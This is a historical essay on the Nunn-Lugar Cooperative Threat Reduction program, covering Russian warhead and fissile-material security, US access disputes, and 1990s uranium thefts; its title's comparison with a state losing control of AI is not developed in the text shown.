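# Why Russia Showed the United States Its Nuclear Security Weaknesses, and Whether a State Losing Control of AI Could Do the Same

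## What was Cooperative Threat Reduction?

Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) is a United States government program that pays to secure and dismantle weapons of mass destruction abroad. Congress created it in December 1991, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved, and for two decades most of the money went to the former Soviet republics, above all Russia. Many people call it the Nunn-Lugar program after its sponsors, Democratic senator Sam Nunn and Republican senator Richard Lugar. By 2012 Congress had appropriated more than $13 billion for work of this kind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*.

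To get the money, Russian officials had to let Americans learn that Russia was poorly guarding some of its bomb material and some of the warheads the Soviet Union had built largely for use against America. In the foreword to the Defense Department's official history, Harahan's *With Courage and Persistence* (2014), Nunn and Lugar call the opening of Russian defence sites "improbable". To understand why Russia agreed, and whether a government losing control of an AI system might do something similar, we first need to know what there was to hide, which depends on how the Soviet Union had guarded its weapons.

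### How the Soviet Union guarded its weapons, and why that failed

Soviet nuclear security relied much more on people and the country's closed society than on sensors or inventories. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe large guard forces that controlled travel across the national border and in and out of closed cities and the plants inside them. *25 Years of Nuclear Security Cooperation*, a chronology of the program (Budjeryn, Saradzhyan and Tobey, 2017), counts some ten such cities in the nuclear complex. Officials knew them by postal codes, and no map showed them until 1992. Staff were loyal, well paid and respected, and the KGB, the Soviet secret police, watched them as it watched other citizens. The secret police had been part of the atomic program from the beginning. In the 1940s the NKVD, a forerunner of the KGB, had the power to set up and run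 its own nuclear laboratories and factories, according to the CIA's *Cold War Atomic Intel*.

The people who designed this system worried about spies. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist quoted in The Foreign Service Journal (2007), says that the controls "weren't focused on theft" and that a closed society could get by with lower security at the perimeter of a plant. An employee who carried plutonium out through the gate would have had no way of leaving the country undetected, and great trouble finding a buyer, since the KGB noticed meetings with foreigners. The US embassy in Moscow took a similar view in a November 1994 cable, which The Black Vault published as *Overview of Nuclear Material Protection, Control and Accounting in Russia* (2020). The diplomats wrote that Soviet practice had isolated the materials and the specialists and protected them against outside threats, which often meant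 American spying or sabotage. They judged that few if any of Russia's existing systems would meet US standards.

Thin fences were a reasonable way to save money while the Soviet state controlled its borders, watched its nuclear staff and kept them economically secure. When the state collapsed in 1991, the borders loosened, the surveillance largely disappeared, and staff lost their economic security, as Physics Today's *Fissile Material Security in the Post-Cold War World* describes. In February 1992, managers at one of the two Russian weapons laboratories told the visiting US Secretary of State, James Baker, that the average salary was $15 a month. In July 1993, Viktor Mikhailov, the minister of atomic energy, wrote to President Boris Yeltsin that staff at both laboratories had not received that month's pay. *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked* (Blanton and Savranskaya,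 2016) reproduces the letter. A year later, workers in the closed cities of Siberia and the Urals had gone four months without wages, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Sites*. Later, Vladimir Nechai, the director of one of the weapons laboratories, killed himself, partly out of shame at the state of his institute. His staff had not been paid for five months, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*.

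The Soviet security system had relied on these employees' honesty, with the KGB as a backup, and after 1991 neither was certain. Fixing this required the ordinary safeguards of a plant whose managers don't assume that workers are honest: fences, detectors at the doors, cameras, and an exact count of what was in the vaults. Russia had little money for any of it in the early 1990s.

Nobody knew how many nuclear weapons or how much bomb material would go missing. Dick Cheney, then US Secretary of Defense, said on television in December 1991 that the Soviets might have 25,000 to 30,000 weapons, and that as many as 250 could escape their control even if they kept 99 percent. Blanton and Savranskaya write that none did. But some bomb material was apparently stolen from Russian facilities. Physics Today lists seizures in Russia, the Czech Republic and Germany of plutonium, in amounts under a kilogram,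 and of several kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

### Warheads, fissile material and their keepers

A nuclear warhead is a finished explosive device, bulky enough that anyone counting warheads will notice if one is missing. Harahan puts the Soviet stock at about 27,000, including strategic weapons meant for intercontinental use and smaller tactical ones. Fissile material is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction, and it exists in many forms and containers, at every stage of processing. Budjeryn and colleagues estimate that Russia had 1,300 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 120 to 170 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, spread over some 60 sites and hundreds of buildings. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, estimates that 25 kilograms of the uranium or 8 of the plutonium are enough for one weapon.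 At that rate, the uranium alone would have made about 52,000 bombs, and a plant with imprecise records could lose enough for one without anyone noticing.

Different ministries looked after the warheads and the fissile material. The 12th Main Directorate of the Ministry of Defence (12th GUMO, from its Russian initials) stored, moved and guarded the warheads. The Ministry of Atomic Energy, or Minatom, ran the weapons laboratories and the plants that made and processed fissile material. Yeltsin established Minatom by decree in January 1992, and Putin's government turned it into the agency Rosatom in 2004. Some material was also kept in naval fuel stores and at civilian research reactors. According to a CIA list that Blanton and Savranskaya published, 3,429 strategic warheads were outside Russia, in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, when the Soviet Union broke up. The Russian military had moved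 them all to Russia by the end of 1996.

The two ministries had different attitudes to American help from the start. In October 1991 Mikhailov, then a deputy minister, came to Washington at the invitation of two American non-governmental groups. He told officials and members of Congress that new storage alone for the 15,000 warheads due for dismantlement would cost $2 billion, and he urged Congress to fund a $400 million effort. A month later, at the first formal talks on the subject, Sergei Zelentsov, chief engineer of the Defence Ministry directorate that guarded the warheads, doubted that his side needed assistance. Budjeryn and colleagues record both meetings. The difference lasted and shaped the later dispute over American entry to warhead storage sites.

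### The law of December 1991

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners attempted a coup, held President Mikhail Gorbachev in Crimea and took away the equipment he needed to authorise a nuclear launch. Nunn visited Moscow shortly afterwards and returned convinced that the arsenal was a danger to both countries. He wrote a first bill with the congressman Les Aspin but withdrew it in mid-November because of opposition to aid for the Soviet Union. He then brought in Lugar, and the Harvard physicist Ashton Carter briefed a group of senators on a study of what might happen to the weapons. The Senate passed a new version by 86 votes to 8 before the end of November, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December.

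The provisions form the second title of the U.S. Congress's *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991*, which also provided for transferring surplus tanks to NATO allies. In its findings, Congress noted that Gorbachev had asked for Western help and listed three dangers: the arsenal might be divided among successor states in a way that harmed safety or stability; weapons or their components might be stolen, seized, sold or used; and weapons or know-how might spread abroad. The act let the president transfer up to $400 million from the Defense Department's existing 1992 funds to a program that the department would run. A separate title allowed up to $100 million for flying in food and medicine.

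According to the Congressional Research Service, critics in the Senate objected that the money was foreign aid the American military could have used itself, and that it would free Soviet funds for new weapons. Several of the law's conditions seem to address the second complaint. Before any aid was sent, the president had to certify that the recipient was committed to spending substantial resources of its own on destroying weapons, forgoing military modernisation beyond legitimate defence needs, and keeping the fissile components of destroyed warheads out of new ones. He also had to certify that it was committed to arms control agreements, human rights, and "facilitating United States verification of weapons destruction". Congress wanted proof that weapons had been destroyed, but it did not ask recipients to show how well they guarded the weapons they kept, although that later became the most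 delicate part of the programme.

Little happened at first. In July 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits spending for Congress, reported in *Russian Nuclear Weapons* that a lack of money had not been a problem and that most of the $400 million was not yet tied to any project. The Congressional Research Service blames slow coordination among American agencies, mistrust, Russian secrecy, and the legal requirement for an agreement with each recipient before any spending could begin.

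### Who paid for what

The Defense Department provided all the funding in the early years and later kept the work on warheads and missiles. It supplied equipment for moving and storing warheads, and it paid to cut up missiles, silos, bombers and submarines. Its other projects included the destruction of chemical weapons and a large store for fissile material from dismantled warheads at Mayak, a plutonium complex in the Urals.

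Work on the rest of the fissile material was called material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A), which means guarding the material, restricting access to it and keeping count of it. The first agreement with Minatom, in September 1993, drew $10 million from the Defense Department's program. In 1994 the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories began dealing directly with their Russian counterparts, and in September 1995 President Bill Clinton gave the department formal charge of the MPC&A work. The department's own budget for this work began in fiscal year 1996 according to the chronology by Budjeryn and colleagues, or in 1997 according to the Congressional Research Service. The State Department took over the grants meant to keep weapons scientists from selling their knowledge.

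So two main channels developed. The Defense Department worked with the Russian military on warheads, and the Energy Department worked with Minatom on nuclear material. The division was not strict, since the Energy Department also improved security at the Russian navy's warhead sites, finishing there in 2006.

### The umbrella agreement of 1992

Bush and Yeltsin concluded the agreement that gave this work its legal basis at their Washington summit on 17 June 1992. The *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992) has fourteen short articles. SSD stands for "safe, secure dismantlement". People called it the umbrella agreement because each project had its own implementing agreement under it. If the two conflicted, the umbrella agreement prevailed. The first three implementing agreements, concluded on the day of the summit, covered armoured blankets to protect warheads in transit,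 containers for fissile material, and equipment for responding to accidents.

In Article VII, Russia agreed to bring no claims, apart from contractual ones, against the United States, its personnel or its contractors for damage to Russian state property or for the death or injury of Russian personnel. Russia also accepted liability for harm to third parties from anything an American employee or contractor did on official duty. The article makes no exception for deliberate damage. Russian officials later complained about this, as Arms Control Today reported in 1999, and a US official replied that it was a Russian "interpretation". The wording gives the Russians a fair case. A separate 1998 agreement between the two governments on plutonium disposition excluded intentional acts from the protection. Article IX gave US government employees on the program personal immunity, with the same status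 as an embassy's administrative and technical staff.

Articles X and XI exempted the United States and its contractors from Russian tax on the program's activities, including purchases inside Russia, and let them bring equipment in and take it out without licences, duties or customs inspection. These exemptions ensured that American money voted for dismantling missiles did not end up in the general Russian budget, but they also meant that foreign cargo for Russia's nuclear complex entered the country without the usual checks.

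The right to audit, in Article XIII, matters most for the question of what Russia showed the United States. On request, US representatives could examine how Russia used anything they had provided, "if possible at sites of their location or use", and could inspect the related records until three years after the agreement ended. The two sides still had to agree on the procedures. The right covered only American goods and services, so an auditor could ask where the blankets had gone but had no right to see a warhead, or to learn how many there were or how soldiers guarded them. The words "if possible" also left Russia room to refuse a site visit.

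Russia's promises on liability, immunity and taxes were to continue indefinitely even if the agreement lapsed, while American spending depended on what Congress appropriated. Susan Koch, a former US official, explains the imbalance in *Cooperative Threat Reduction Negotiations*. In early 1992 Russia had almost no treaties or domestic laws of its own on such matters, while the American side could draw on defence assistance agreements with other countries. Russia was also desperate economically, and both presidents wanted something to sign at the summit. Koch thinks Moscow later came to regard the terms as a result of its inexperience, though she warns that her reading of Russian thinking is speculative. The terms also governed the Energy Department's work. The later MPC&A agreement, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Strengthening Long-Term Nuclear Security* (2006), places all activity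 under the 1992 terms as the two governments extended them in 1999.

### Timeline, 1991 to 2015

Most of these dates come from Budjeryn and colleagues.

- **August 1991:** The coup against Gorbachev fails.
- **12 December 1991:** Bush signs the Nunn-Lugar law.
- **25 December 1991:** Gorbachev resigns and passes control of the nuclear arsenal to Yeltsin.
- **17 June 1992:** The United States and Russia conclude the umbrella agreement.
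- **2 September 1993:** The United States and Minatom sign their first agreement on MPC&A.
- **September 1995:** Clinton puts the Energy Department in charge of MPC&A.
- **November 1996:** The last strategic missiles leave Belarus for Russia.
- **June 1999:** The two governments extend the umbrella agreement for seven years.
- **April 2002:** The United States suspends new CTR projects in Russia.
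- **24 February 2005:** Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin agree at Bratislava to speed up security work at Russian nuclear sites.
- **October 2012:** Russia announces that it does not want to extend the umbrella agreement again.
- **June 2013:** The umbrella agreement expires, and a narrower protocol takes its place.
- **November and December 2014:** Russia tells the United States that it will approve no new nuclear security projects for 2015, and ends cooperation at most sites.

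## What did Russia show the United States about the security of its warheads?

The officers who guarded Russia's warheads discussed rail transport with the Americans years before they let any American near a working storage site. Foreigners could pay for a railcar or a steel container and inspect it at a factory or depot without learning where Russia kept its weapons. To inspect a storage site, they had to go there, and its location was a state secret under Russian law. The aid therefore began with transport, and the serious arguments began when it extended to the storage sites.

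### Containers, railcars and trains

The first agreements of 1992 covered armoured blankets and equipment for accidents. In January 1995 Colonel General Yevgeny Maslin, head of the 12th GUMO, asked for much more at a Moscow meeting of a joint security group that he chaired with the American general Roland Lajoie. He requested 150 armoured containers that would stop armour-piercing bullets, survive a fire of 800 degrees Celsius and keep out anyone without authority to open them. He explained that the General Staff expected to ship up to 2,000 warheads a year to Minatom's plants for dismantlement. Harahan quotes him as saying that his side was "already talking about terrorism then". The Pentagon signed an agreement in under three months, and a British firm built the containers over the next two years.

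The Americans learned from the request alone roughly how many warheads would travel by rail each year, and that the general responsible for them thought thieves might attack a train. While testing the new containers, Russian technicians revealed that their railcars needed new chains to hold the load down. These facts would have been of little use to an enemy planning a nuclear strike, because a train's location changes from day to day.

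In August 1998 the rouble collapsed, and the Ministry of Defence, which could no longer afford to run its own warhead trains, asked the United States to pay for them. Harahan thinks that neither side would have considered this a few years earlier. Negotiators spent 1999 looking for a way to prove that the money was spent on trains, and settled on a "facilitating agent", at first the American company GeoLogistics. Its staff tracked each train and recommended a payment to the railway ministry for the kilometres covered, at published tariffs, but never looked inside the sealed and guarded cars. In 2000 the United States paid $5 million for about ten trains, which carried some 800 warheads. By 2002 the 12th GUMO planned to run 66 trains a year, and two years later it planned to run 72.

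The railcars were even easier to check. Russia had more than 200 of them for nuclear weapons, and from January 2000 it sent them to a factory in Tver, north of Moscow, for repairs paid for by the United States. American auditors could review the maintenance records and count the finished cars without visiting a military site.

In 1995 Maslin also agreed to a computerised warhead inventory, because the existing one depended on manual accounts and old computers. He asked for American polygraphs and drug and alcohol testing equipment to use on the directorate's 30,000 personnel, which amounted to admitting that the guards might be the problem. According to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), a senior Defence Ministry official told the Americans in 1999 that insiders who knew the security systems were the greatest threat.

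In the inventory project, Russian officers were willing to say that their record-keeping was out of date, but they did not share the records. In June 2001, Colonel General Igor Valynkin, who succeeded Maslin, changed the plan so that the new system would link 18 sites, down from about 30, and would no longer account for every weapon in the national stockpile.

### The fences and the camera in the locked box

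The 12th GUMO told the Pentagon that its storage sites needed better fences, but not how many sites it had or where they were. In April 1997 Maslin and Lajoie launched a project called "Quick Fix", under which the United States would buy fencing for 50 sites. Each set had three layers of fence, and the middle one carried a vibration cable and microwave sensors to detect intruders. A Russian firm, Tensor, made the fencing. The 12th GUMO agreed to take delivery, move the sets to the sites and put them up at its own expense. In 1998 the navy, the air force and the missile troops handed it responsibility for warhead security at 73 more sites, and Valynkin raised the request to 123 sites.

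Congress wanted American auditors to see that the Russians were using the fences as intended. The audit article of the umbrella agreement allowed this "if possible", but the Russian General Staff had no intention of letting the auditors in. As a compromise, the two sides agreed in the autumn of 1997 to put a camera in a locked box some distance from the storage site, with seals and joint custody. During an audit, the American team chief would unlock the box and hand the camera to a Russian officer, who would go to the site, photograph the new fence and sensors with the date and time on each picture, and bring the photographs back. Because the sites were remote and the officer had little time, American officials judged that the pictures would be sufficient evidence. Lugar persuaded key legislators to agree.

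A photograph of this kind could show that a new fence was standing, but not whether the sensors worked or how quickly guards responded to an alarm. Congress had asked whether Russia was diverting American goods, and such a photograph was a reasonable answer.

However, it did nothing to get the fences installed. Deliveries began in late 1997. According to GAO, the Defence Ministry reported in spring 2002 that it had installed 42 of the 123 kilometres of fencing the Pentagon had bought, but did not say at which sites. The work was more than two years behind schedule. The Pentagon estimated that experienced contractors would charge about $1 million per kilometre, money the ministry did not have. The Pentagon had the money, but American procurement rules kept it from paying for work its staff could not inspect, and it insisted on physical access for inspections.

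So most of the fencing stayed in its crates. Digges (2002), writing for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, confirmed the story with current and former American officials, who told him the two sides had discussed accepting a Polaroid of someone standing in front of a new fence with a current newspaper. A source in the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, told him the delay was also due to concern that the shipments might contain spying equipment. That is hard to believe of the fences, since a Russian company had made them, but the fear of American inspectors was real. Either money from Moscow or permission for an American to visit would have got the fences out of their crates, but neither came for five years.

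Harold Smith, who oversaw the program at the Pentagon during the Clinton administration, writes in *Consolidating Threat Reduction* that officers of the 12th GUMO said the law forbade access, but gave obscure answers when he and his colleagues asked which law. Lawyers in Moscow also found no one provision that forbade it, though they concluded that Russian laws and decrees taken together gave the claim some substance. They also thought that the 1992 umbrella agreement offered a legal way to grant access if the Russians wanted to. Smith emphasizes the officers' pride and concern for their careers. The commander of a storage site belonged to an elite corps that had guarded nuclear weapons for half a century, and he would expect American experts to find fault with his work and his superiors to hear about it. This is an American's interpretation, but it fits the officers' behaviour. They asked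 freely for equipment, which implied that the state had given them too little, but resisted visits that might have suggested they were doing their jobs badly.

### A showroom at Sergiev Posad

To get round the problem, Maslin proposed that the United States pay for a centre at Sergiev Posad, a military site north-east of Moscow, where both sides could test security equipment and train Russian guards. Under an unwritten understanding, a "curtain" would separate the centre, where Americans could come and go fairly freely, from the real storage sites, which would stay closed. Valynkin opened the centre with his American counterpart in November 1999 in front of about 50 journalists. He welcomed the help and said that Russia's weapons were secure and would remain so.

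At the centre, the Americans could learn what equipment the Russians wanted and how they planned to train their guards. The two sides agreed on a standard package of cameras, intrusion detectors, access controls and vehicle barriers without mentioning any particular site's weaknesses. GAO put the cost of testing and evaluating the package at $35 million.

A standard package is of limited use until someone adapts it to a particular site. A fence has to follow the ground, and designers need to know where an intruder would come from and how far away the guards are. The Pentagon therefore wanted an assessment of each site before it installed anything beyond fencing. In early 2000 it estimated that buying and delivering the full package would cost $572.4 million, and at that cost it could no longer avoid the question of access. By 2001 William Moon, who managed the warhead security projects, had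 concluded that he could not justify any more of them without access, but Valynkin's staff were asking him for more.

As a gesture of good faith, the ministry let American contractors into one storage site, at the Aleysk missile base in Siberia. The American company Bechtel managed the Russian firms that installed the first full set of equipment there in spring 2001. Russia had already disbanded the missile division at Aleysk, so it was probably among the least sensitive sites to show. When GAO reported two years later, Pentagon staff had seen only two warhead sites, both for demonstrations.

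### Why the navy's sites opened sooner

The Russian navy dealt with the US Energy Department and let the Americans in much earlier. In March 1995, after thieves had taken some of the navy's reactor fuel, its commander asked the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre in Moscow, to set up better protection. The Energy Department joined the work at a fuel store near Murmansk. The project went well enough that the navy also asked for help protecting its warheads, and the department began that work in 1999.

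According to Harahan, the Russians set tight conditions. They insisted on an American technical team of only four people, and the same team worked at each site. Kurchatov acted as general contractor, so the Americans dealt with Russian scientists as well as officers. A confidentiality agreement barred either side from publishing anything without the other's consent. An admiral and his staff inspected every finished site and certified it in writing before the Americans saw it, and the contractors had to demonstrate the results before they were paid.

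By January 2003 the Energy Department had improved security at 33 of the 36 sites for which the navy had requested help. Of these, 24 were operational sites, such as piers where crews loaded nuclear missiles onto submarines. American staff had visited some sites as many as four times, and GAO's auditors saw two. But the department had never visited nine of the 33 sites, in some cases because the Defence Ministry restricted access and in others because American staff could make only a limited number of trips a year.

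American officials offered GAO two explanations for the difference. The Energy Department sent civilian specialists, whereas the 12th GUMO may have been reluctant to admit military personnel from the Pentagon. Alternatively, Russian law may have treated long-term storage as more sensitive than operational bases. Smith, by contrast, thought that Russian officers would be least willing to admit Americans to bases where tactical weapons served current war plans. The navy's piers are a partial counterexample, although he was thinking mainly of battlefield weapons. I would add two other possible explanations, the navy's experience of theft and the terms of the arrangement. Because the two cases differed in all these respects, the evidence does not show which mattered most.

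In January 2003, new guidelines in Washington ruled out aid to most operational sites, including some that the navy had opened to the Americans, because better security there might strengthen Russia's nuclear forces. The Energy Department had already installed fences, barriers and guard towers at piers and missile-loading sites, but it cancelled the more thorough work it had planned for many of them.

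### Eight storage sites after September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 broke the deadlock over the 12th GUMO's sites. Within weeks, according to Harahan, its generals and Pentagon officials had agreed on the kind of access Americans would have. The defence minister asked the cabinet for permission, and the chief of the General Staff wrote to Washington naming eight sites where work could begin. Smith dates the decision to 1 April 2002 and credits the prime minister, Mikhail Kasyanov, who announced it quietly. He describes access as three inspections for each site, limited to the areas where the United States was paying for improvements. He also counts fewer sites than Harahan, four at first and two added later.

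In 2002 the Bush administration declined to certify that Russia was meeting its arms control commitments, which froze new American contracts for warhead security. The administration chiefly doubted Russia's openness about chemical and biological weapons. Moon and a colleague were ready to fly to Moscow when the freeze began. Kenneth Luongo, who ran a private group that advised both governments on nuclear security, told Digges that Washington had stopped the work just as years of effort were producing results. The freeze lasted six to eight months, depending on the source.

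In February 2003 the two defence ministries signed an access agreement, though GAO warned that more delays were possible. Work went ahead, and sped up after the Bratislava summit of 2005. By the last years of the project, the 12th GUMO was allowing contractors to keep up to 150 workers at a large national storage site and 75 at a smaller one. From February 2008 its commander and other generals were due to tour the sites with the American managers, who had noticed that Russian contractors worked better when senior people from both countries visited. Hunter Lutinski, one of those managers, finished inspecting the last site, in the Russian Far East, on 31 December 2008.

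Lutinski inspected the perimeter fence there. GAO reported in 2003 that both American departments needed to see fences, gates and guard buildings. They did not ask to enter the warhead bunkers because they planned little work inside them. The dispute had therefore always concerned the outside of the sites. At their most open, the Russians let Americans see how hard it would be to break in, but the Americans learned little about what an intruder would find.

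### General Habiger's visits

Some Americans had visited Russian warhead storage sites as guests long before this. General Eugene Habiger, who commanded America's long-range nuclear forces as head of US Strategic Command, toured storage facilities in October 1997 and June 1998 to look at safety and security. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons in Russia* reports that he said he was impressed and had no serious concerns about the security of Russia's weapons. He also said the Russians lacked many of the electronic devices that Americans used and relied more on manpower. He had seen only strategic weapons, and he acknowledged that his tour provided no information about how Russia stored tactical ones.

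Habiger knew what good security looked like, so he could judge the guards and procedures he saw better than a politician on the same tour could. But his hosts decided where he went. If only five of the 52 sites for which the 12th GUMO wanted new fencing had been well guarded, two sites picked at random would both have been well guarded less than 1% of the time, but his hosts could have shown him two good ones every time. A good impression from a guided tour is therefore weak evidence about the sites that were not on it. A bad impression would have been much stronger evidence, because it would have meant that even the sites the hosts chose to show were poorly guarded.

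The Russians' own requests are another reason not to generalize from Habiger's verdict. In October 1997, the month of his first tour, the Pentagon approved shipment of the first three sets of "Quick Fix" fencing, which Maslin had said his sites needed. Security that relies on manpower can also weaken when wages go unpaid. Habiger's second visit, in June 1998, came two months before the rouble collapsed, and some wages in the nuclear complex then went unpaid for months. Even if he was right about every site he saw, his judgement could have been out of date by the winter.

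Russian officers may have been willing to admit Habiger, the commander of America's nuclear forces, but not an auditor, because he had no list of equipment to check, no right to come back and no say over money. He could report that things looked fine, which suited his hosts. An auditor goes to a site that the paying side has chosen and looks for something that may be missing.

### Lebed's missing weapons

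A month before Habiger's first tour, Alexander Lebed, a retired general who had been secretary of Russia's Security Council, alleged that the authorities could not locate 100 of 250 small portable nuclear demolition charges. The Defence Ministry replied that its system kept all nuclear weapons under full control and made unauthorised transport impossible. Some other Russians said that Russia had never had such weapons, while others said that the weapons existed but none was missing. In early October Lebed appeared to withdraw the allegation, saying that he had looked into it and found no evidence of missing weapons. The White House said it had no credible information that any Russian nuclear weapon had ever reached the black market.

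There had been an earlier rumour of this kind. *Nuclear Weapons in Russia* (Woolf, 2001), an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's report, describes claims in March 1992 that Kazakhstan had sold a few warheads to Iran. An Israeli newspaper repeated the claims in April 1998. Russian and Kazakh officials denied them, and American officials said they had no evidence of a sale. Some observers thought the 1998 report was timed to put pressure on Russia over its nuclear cooperation with Iran.

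Habiger's tours could not settle Lebed's claim, because Habiger saw only strategic weapons and portable charges are tactical. A count that outsiders could check could have settled it, but Russia never offered one. The United States could not confirm how fast Russia was dismantling its tactical warheads either. Russian officials said about 2,000 a year, while Smith put the demonstrated rate for non-alert weapons of all kinds at no more than 1,000.

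Still, the evidence is mostly against Lebed. He had no documents to show, he appeared to back down within weeks, and Blanton and Savranskaya wrote 25 years after the Soviet collapse that no warhead had escaped. A denial from the ministry would be weak evidence on its own, because an official who had lost a nuclear weapon would also deny it. The absence of any recovered weapon, buyer or seller over so many years is stronger evidence.

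### How many sites?

Sources give very different numbers for Russia's warhead sites, partly because Russia never published a total and partly because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13 to 15 | Large national storage facilities expected by 2000, leaving out smaller satellite depots | Harahan |
| Fewer than 100, perhaps | Storage facilities for tactical weapons after consolidation | Congressional Research Service |
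| 52 | Geographic locations for which the 12th GUMO wanted fencing | GAO |
| 65 to 123 | Outside estimates of all storage sites | Smith |
| 62 | Warhead sites that the two American departments had improved by late 2006 | Arms Control Today |

Harahan reports that 123 sites were to receive fencing, while GAO reports 123 kilometres of fencing for 52 locations. Both may be right. The original order was for about 50 kilometres at 50 sites, or one kilometre each, and at that rate 123 sites would need 123 kilometres. The 52 locations would then be bases, many with more than one fenced storage area.

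The best total for sites covered by American-funded work is 97. In 2007 GAO reported 62 improved sites and plans for 35 more by the end of 2008. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the Defense and Energy departments had spent about $920 million on those 62 sites and on the security of warheads in transit. The Pentagon's share seems to have been 24 sites, 16 already under way in early 2005 and eight added after Bratislava, on which it spent $388 million. That leaves 73 for the Energy Department, including 25 at the bases of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based missiles. Defense Daily reported that the work at those 25 was complete. The navy's original 36 would bring the count to 61, and the sources do not break down the other dozen.

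The sites on the list did not all receive the same work. The departments called a site secure once it had received "rapid" upgrades, which could be as basic as new locks and equipment for the guards. More thorough upgrades, with cameras, alarms and electronic access control, took a year or two longer. At the start of 2003, only eight of the navy's 33 improved sites had received them. Because of guidelines issued that month, many of the navy's operational sites were due to get only the rapid upgrades.

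## What did Russia show about its plutonium and highly enriched uranium?

Russia let Americans into research institutes and naval fuel stores where it kept some of its plutonium and highly enriched uranium. It kept them out of most buildings in its weapons complex, and those closed buildings held hundreds of tonnes of the material. The 12th GUMO could accept American fences for its warhead sites without letting Americans inside. This was harder for the managers of plutonium and highly enriched uranium because the most likely thief was an employee carrying out a few grams. Stopping such thefts meant changing the doors, scales and records inside the buildings, and the Americans who paid for the changes wanted to see the rooms.

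### Gates without detectors and books without a total

Some of the frankest Russian accounts of the problem came from prosecutors. *Atomic Theft and Atomic Security* (Mytsykov 1995) summarises a review of nuclear plants by the General Prosecutor's office, where Mytsykov worked. He wrote that guards at the gates had no radiation detectors and could only search people at random. At Sevmash, a naval shipyard, nuclear material lay on the first floor of a reactor building that had no alarm, no guard and no proper locks. Mytsykov rejected press claims that bomb material was pouring out of Russia, and he thought protection was generally good enough. But he counted about ten criminal cases in four years and warned that thieves could succeed again. After the prosecutors complained to the government, Mikhailov ordered every plant to check its storage and accounts. Mytsykov saw little improvement in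 the following months.

Nobody could say exactly how much material the guards were protecting. Gennady Pshakin headed the international department of the Institute of Physics and Power Engineering in Obninsk, near Moscow. He explained why in *Gennady Pshakin*, a 1996 interview for the American public television series Frontline. Reactor operators can calculate how much plutonium a batch of fuel should yield, but they can measure it only after processing the fuel. In Stalin's time the secret police ran the project, and people could be killed over a shortfall. So when a batch yielded more than calculated, managers kept the extra off the books to cover later shortfalls.

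The plants that received material did not measure it either and used the producer's figure. If a producer had sent nine full fuel rods and one empty one, the recipient would have recorded ten full ones. Records were also classified at different levels, so staff could not bring them together to compare them. Pshakin thought that a presidential order to count the country's material in a single day would achieve nothing. He said American plants such as Hanford had struggled with similar gaps but had started to deal with them earlier.

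This made theft very hard to detect, because a thief could take unlisted material from the hidden surplus without causing a mismatch between the stock and the records. Even with American help, progress towards a national database was slow. In 2001 GAO found that only 20% of the Russian sites with weapons-usable material were reporting to the database.

### The engineer at Podolsk

Leonid Smirnov worked at the Luch plant in Podolsk, south of Moscow, which made nuclear reactors for the Soviet space program. Over several months in 1992, he stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Potter and Sokova (2002) treat this as the first case that mattered for the spread of nuclear weapons. Smirnov described his method in a Frontline interview, *Yuri Smirnov*, whose title gets his first name wrong.

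According to CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, Smirnov's job included weighing the uranium, recording it and handing it out to research teams. The plant's rules allowed for about 3% to be lost in spills and residues. Smirnov worked neatly and lost less than that, and he estimated he could keep about 1% a month for himself. When his colleagues went out to smoke, he filled a small vial with about 60 grams, wiped it clean, wrapped it in paper and carried it home. The exits had no detectors, and nobody searched his bag. He emptied the vials into a jar on his balcony. Investigators later weighed 1,538 grams, or about 26 vials, of uranium enriched to 90%.

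Inflation had destroyed the value of his pay, and he got the idea from a newspaper article about men who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium. He had no buyer, but he hoped to find one by asking at company offices in Moscow and to get about $500, enough for a refrigerator and a stove.

In October 1992 Smirnov set off for Moscow with the uranium in lead-wrapped containers. At Podolsk station he stopped to greet neighbours who had stolen batteries from the factory where they worked, and the police arrested all of them together. He told the officers what he was carrying because he feared they would open the containers and spill it. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* gives a different reason for the arrest, that the police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment from Luch. In both accounts, the police were not looking for uranium.

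The plant had not noticed the loss because, according to Frontline, Smirnov never took enough uranium at once to show up on its balance sheets. He later said that the plant did not know what to do with the uranium when it came back, since the staff could not add it to their totals. In March 1993 a court gave him three years' probation, when the maximum sentence was ten years in prison.

Smirnov's jar held about a sixteenth of the International Atomic Energy Agency's 25-kilogram threshold for a weapon. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thought such thresholds were falsely reassuring. In *The Potential Threat Due to Inadequate Control over Fissile Material in Russia*, Cochran (1995) told a Senate subcommittee that a state with American technology of the early 1950s could make a one-kiloton device from three to five kilograms.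 By that estimate, Smirnov had 30% to 50% of the material needed for such a device.

### The naval yard near Murmansk

On 27 November 1993 a Russian naval officer walked out of the Sevmorput shipyard in Murmansk with about 4.5 kilograms of uranium from reactor fuel. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Loose Nukes'* reports that his brother, who worked at the yard, had told him how poorly the navy guarded it. The uranium was enriched to only about 20%, so it was much less useful for a bomb than Smirnov's. The thieves hid it in a garage and looked for a buyer.

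The Christian Science Monitor's *Trafficking of nuclear material* reports that about seven months later, one of the officers involved asked a colleague whether he knew any buyers, and the colleague told the authorities. Again the thieves gave themselves away, and the navy's own checks did not catch them. Bellona (2002) describes a 1992 theft of 15 kilograms in the Murmansk region, in which the thief cut through a padlock. The other accounts give neither that amount nor that year, so this is probably a garbled version of the 1993 theft.

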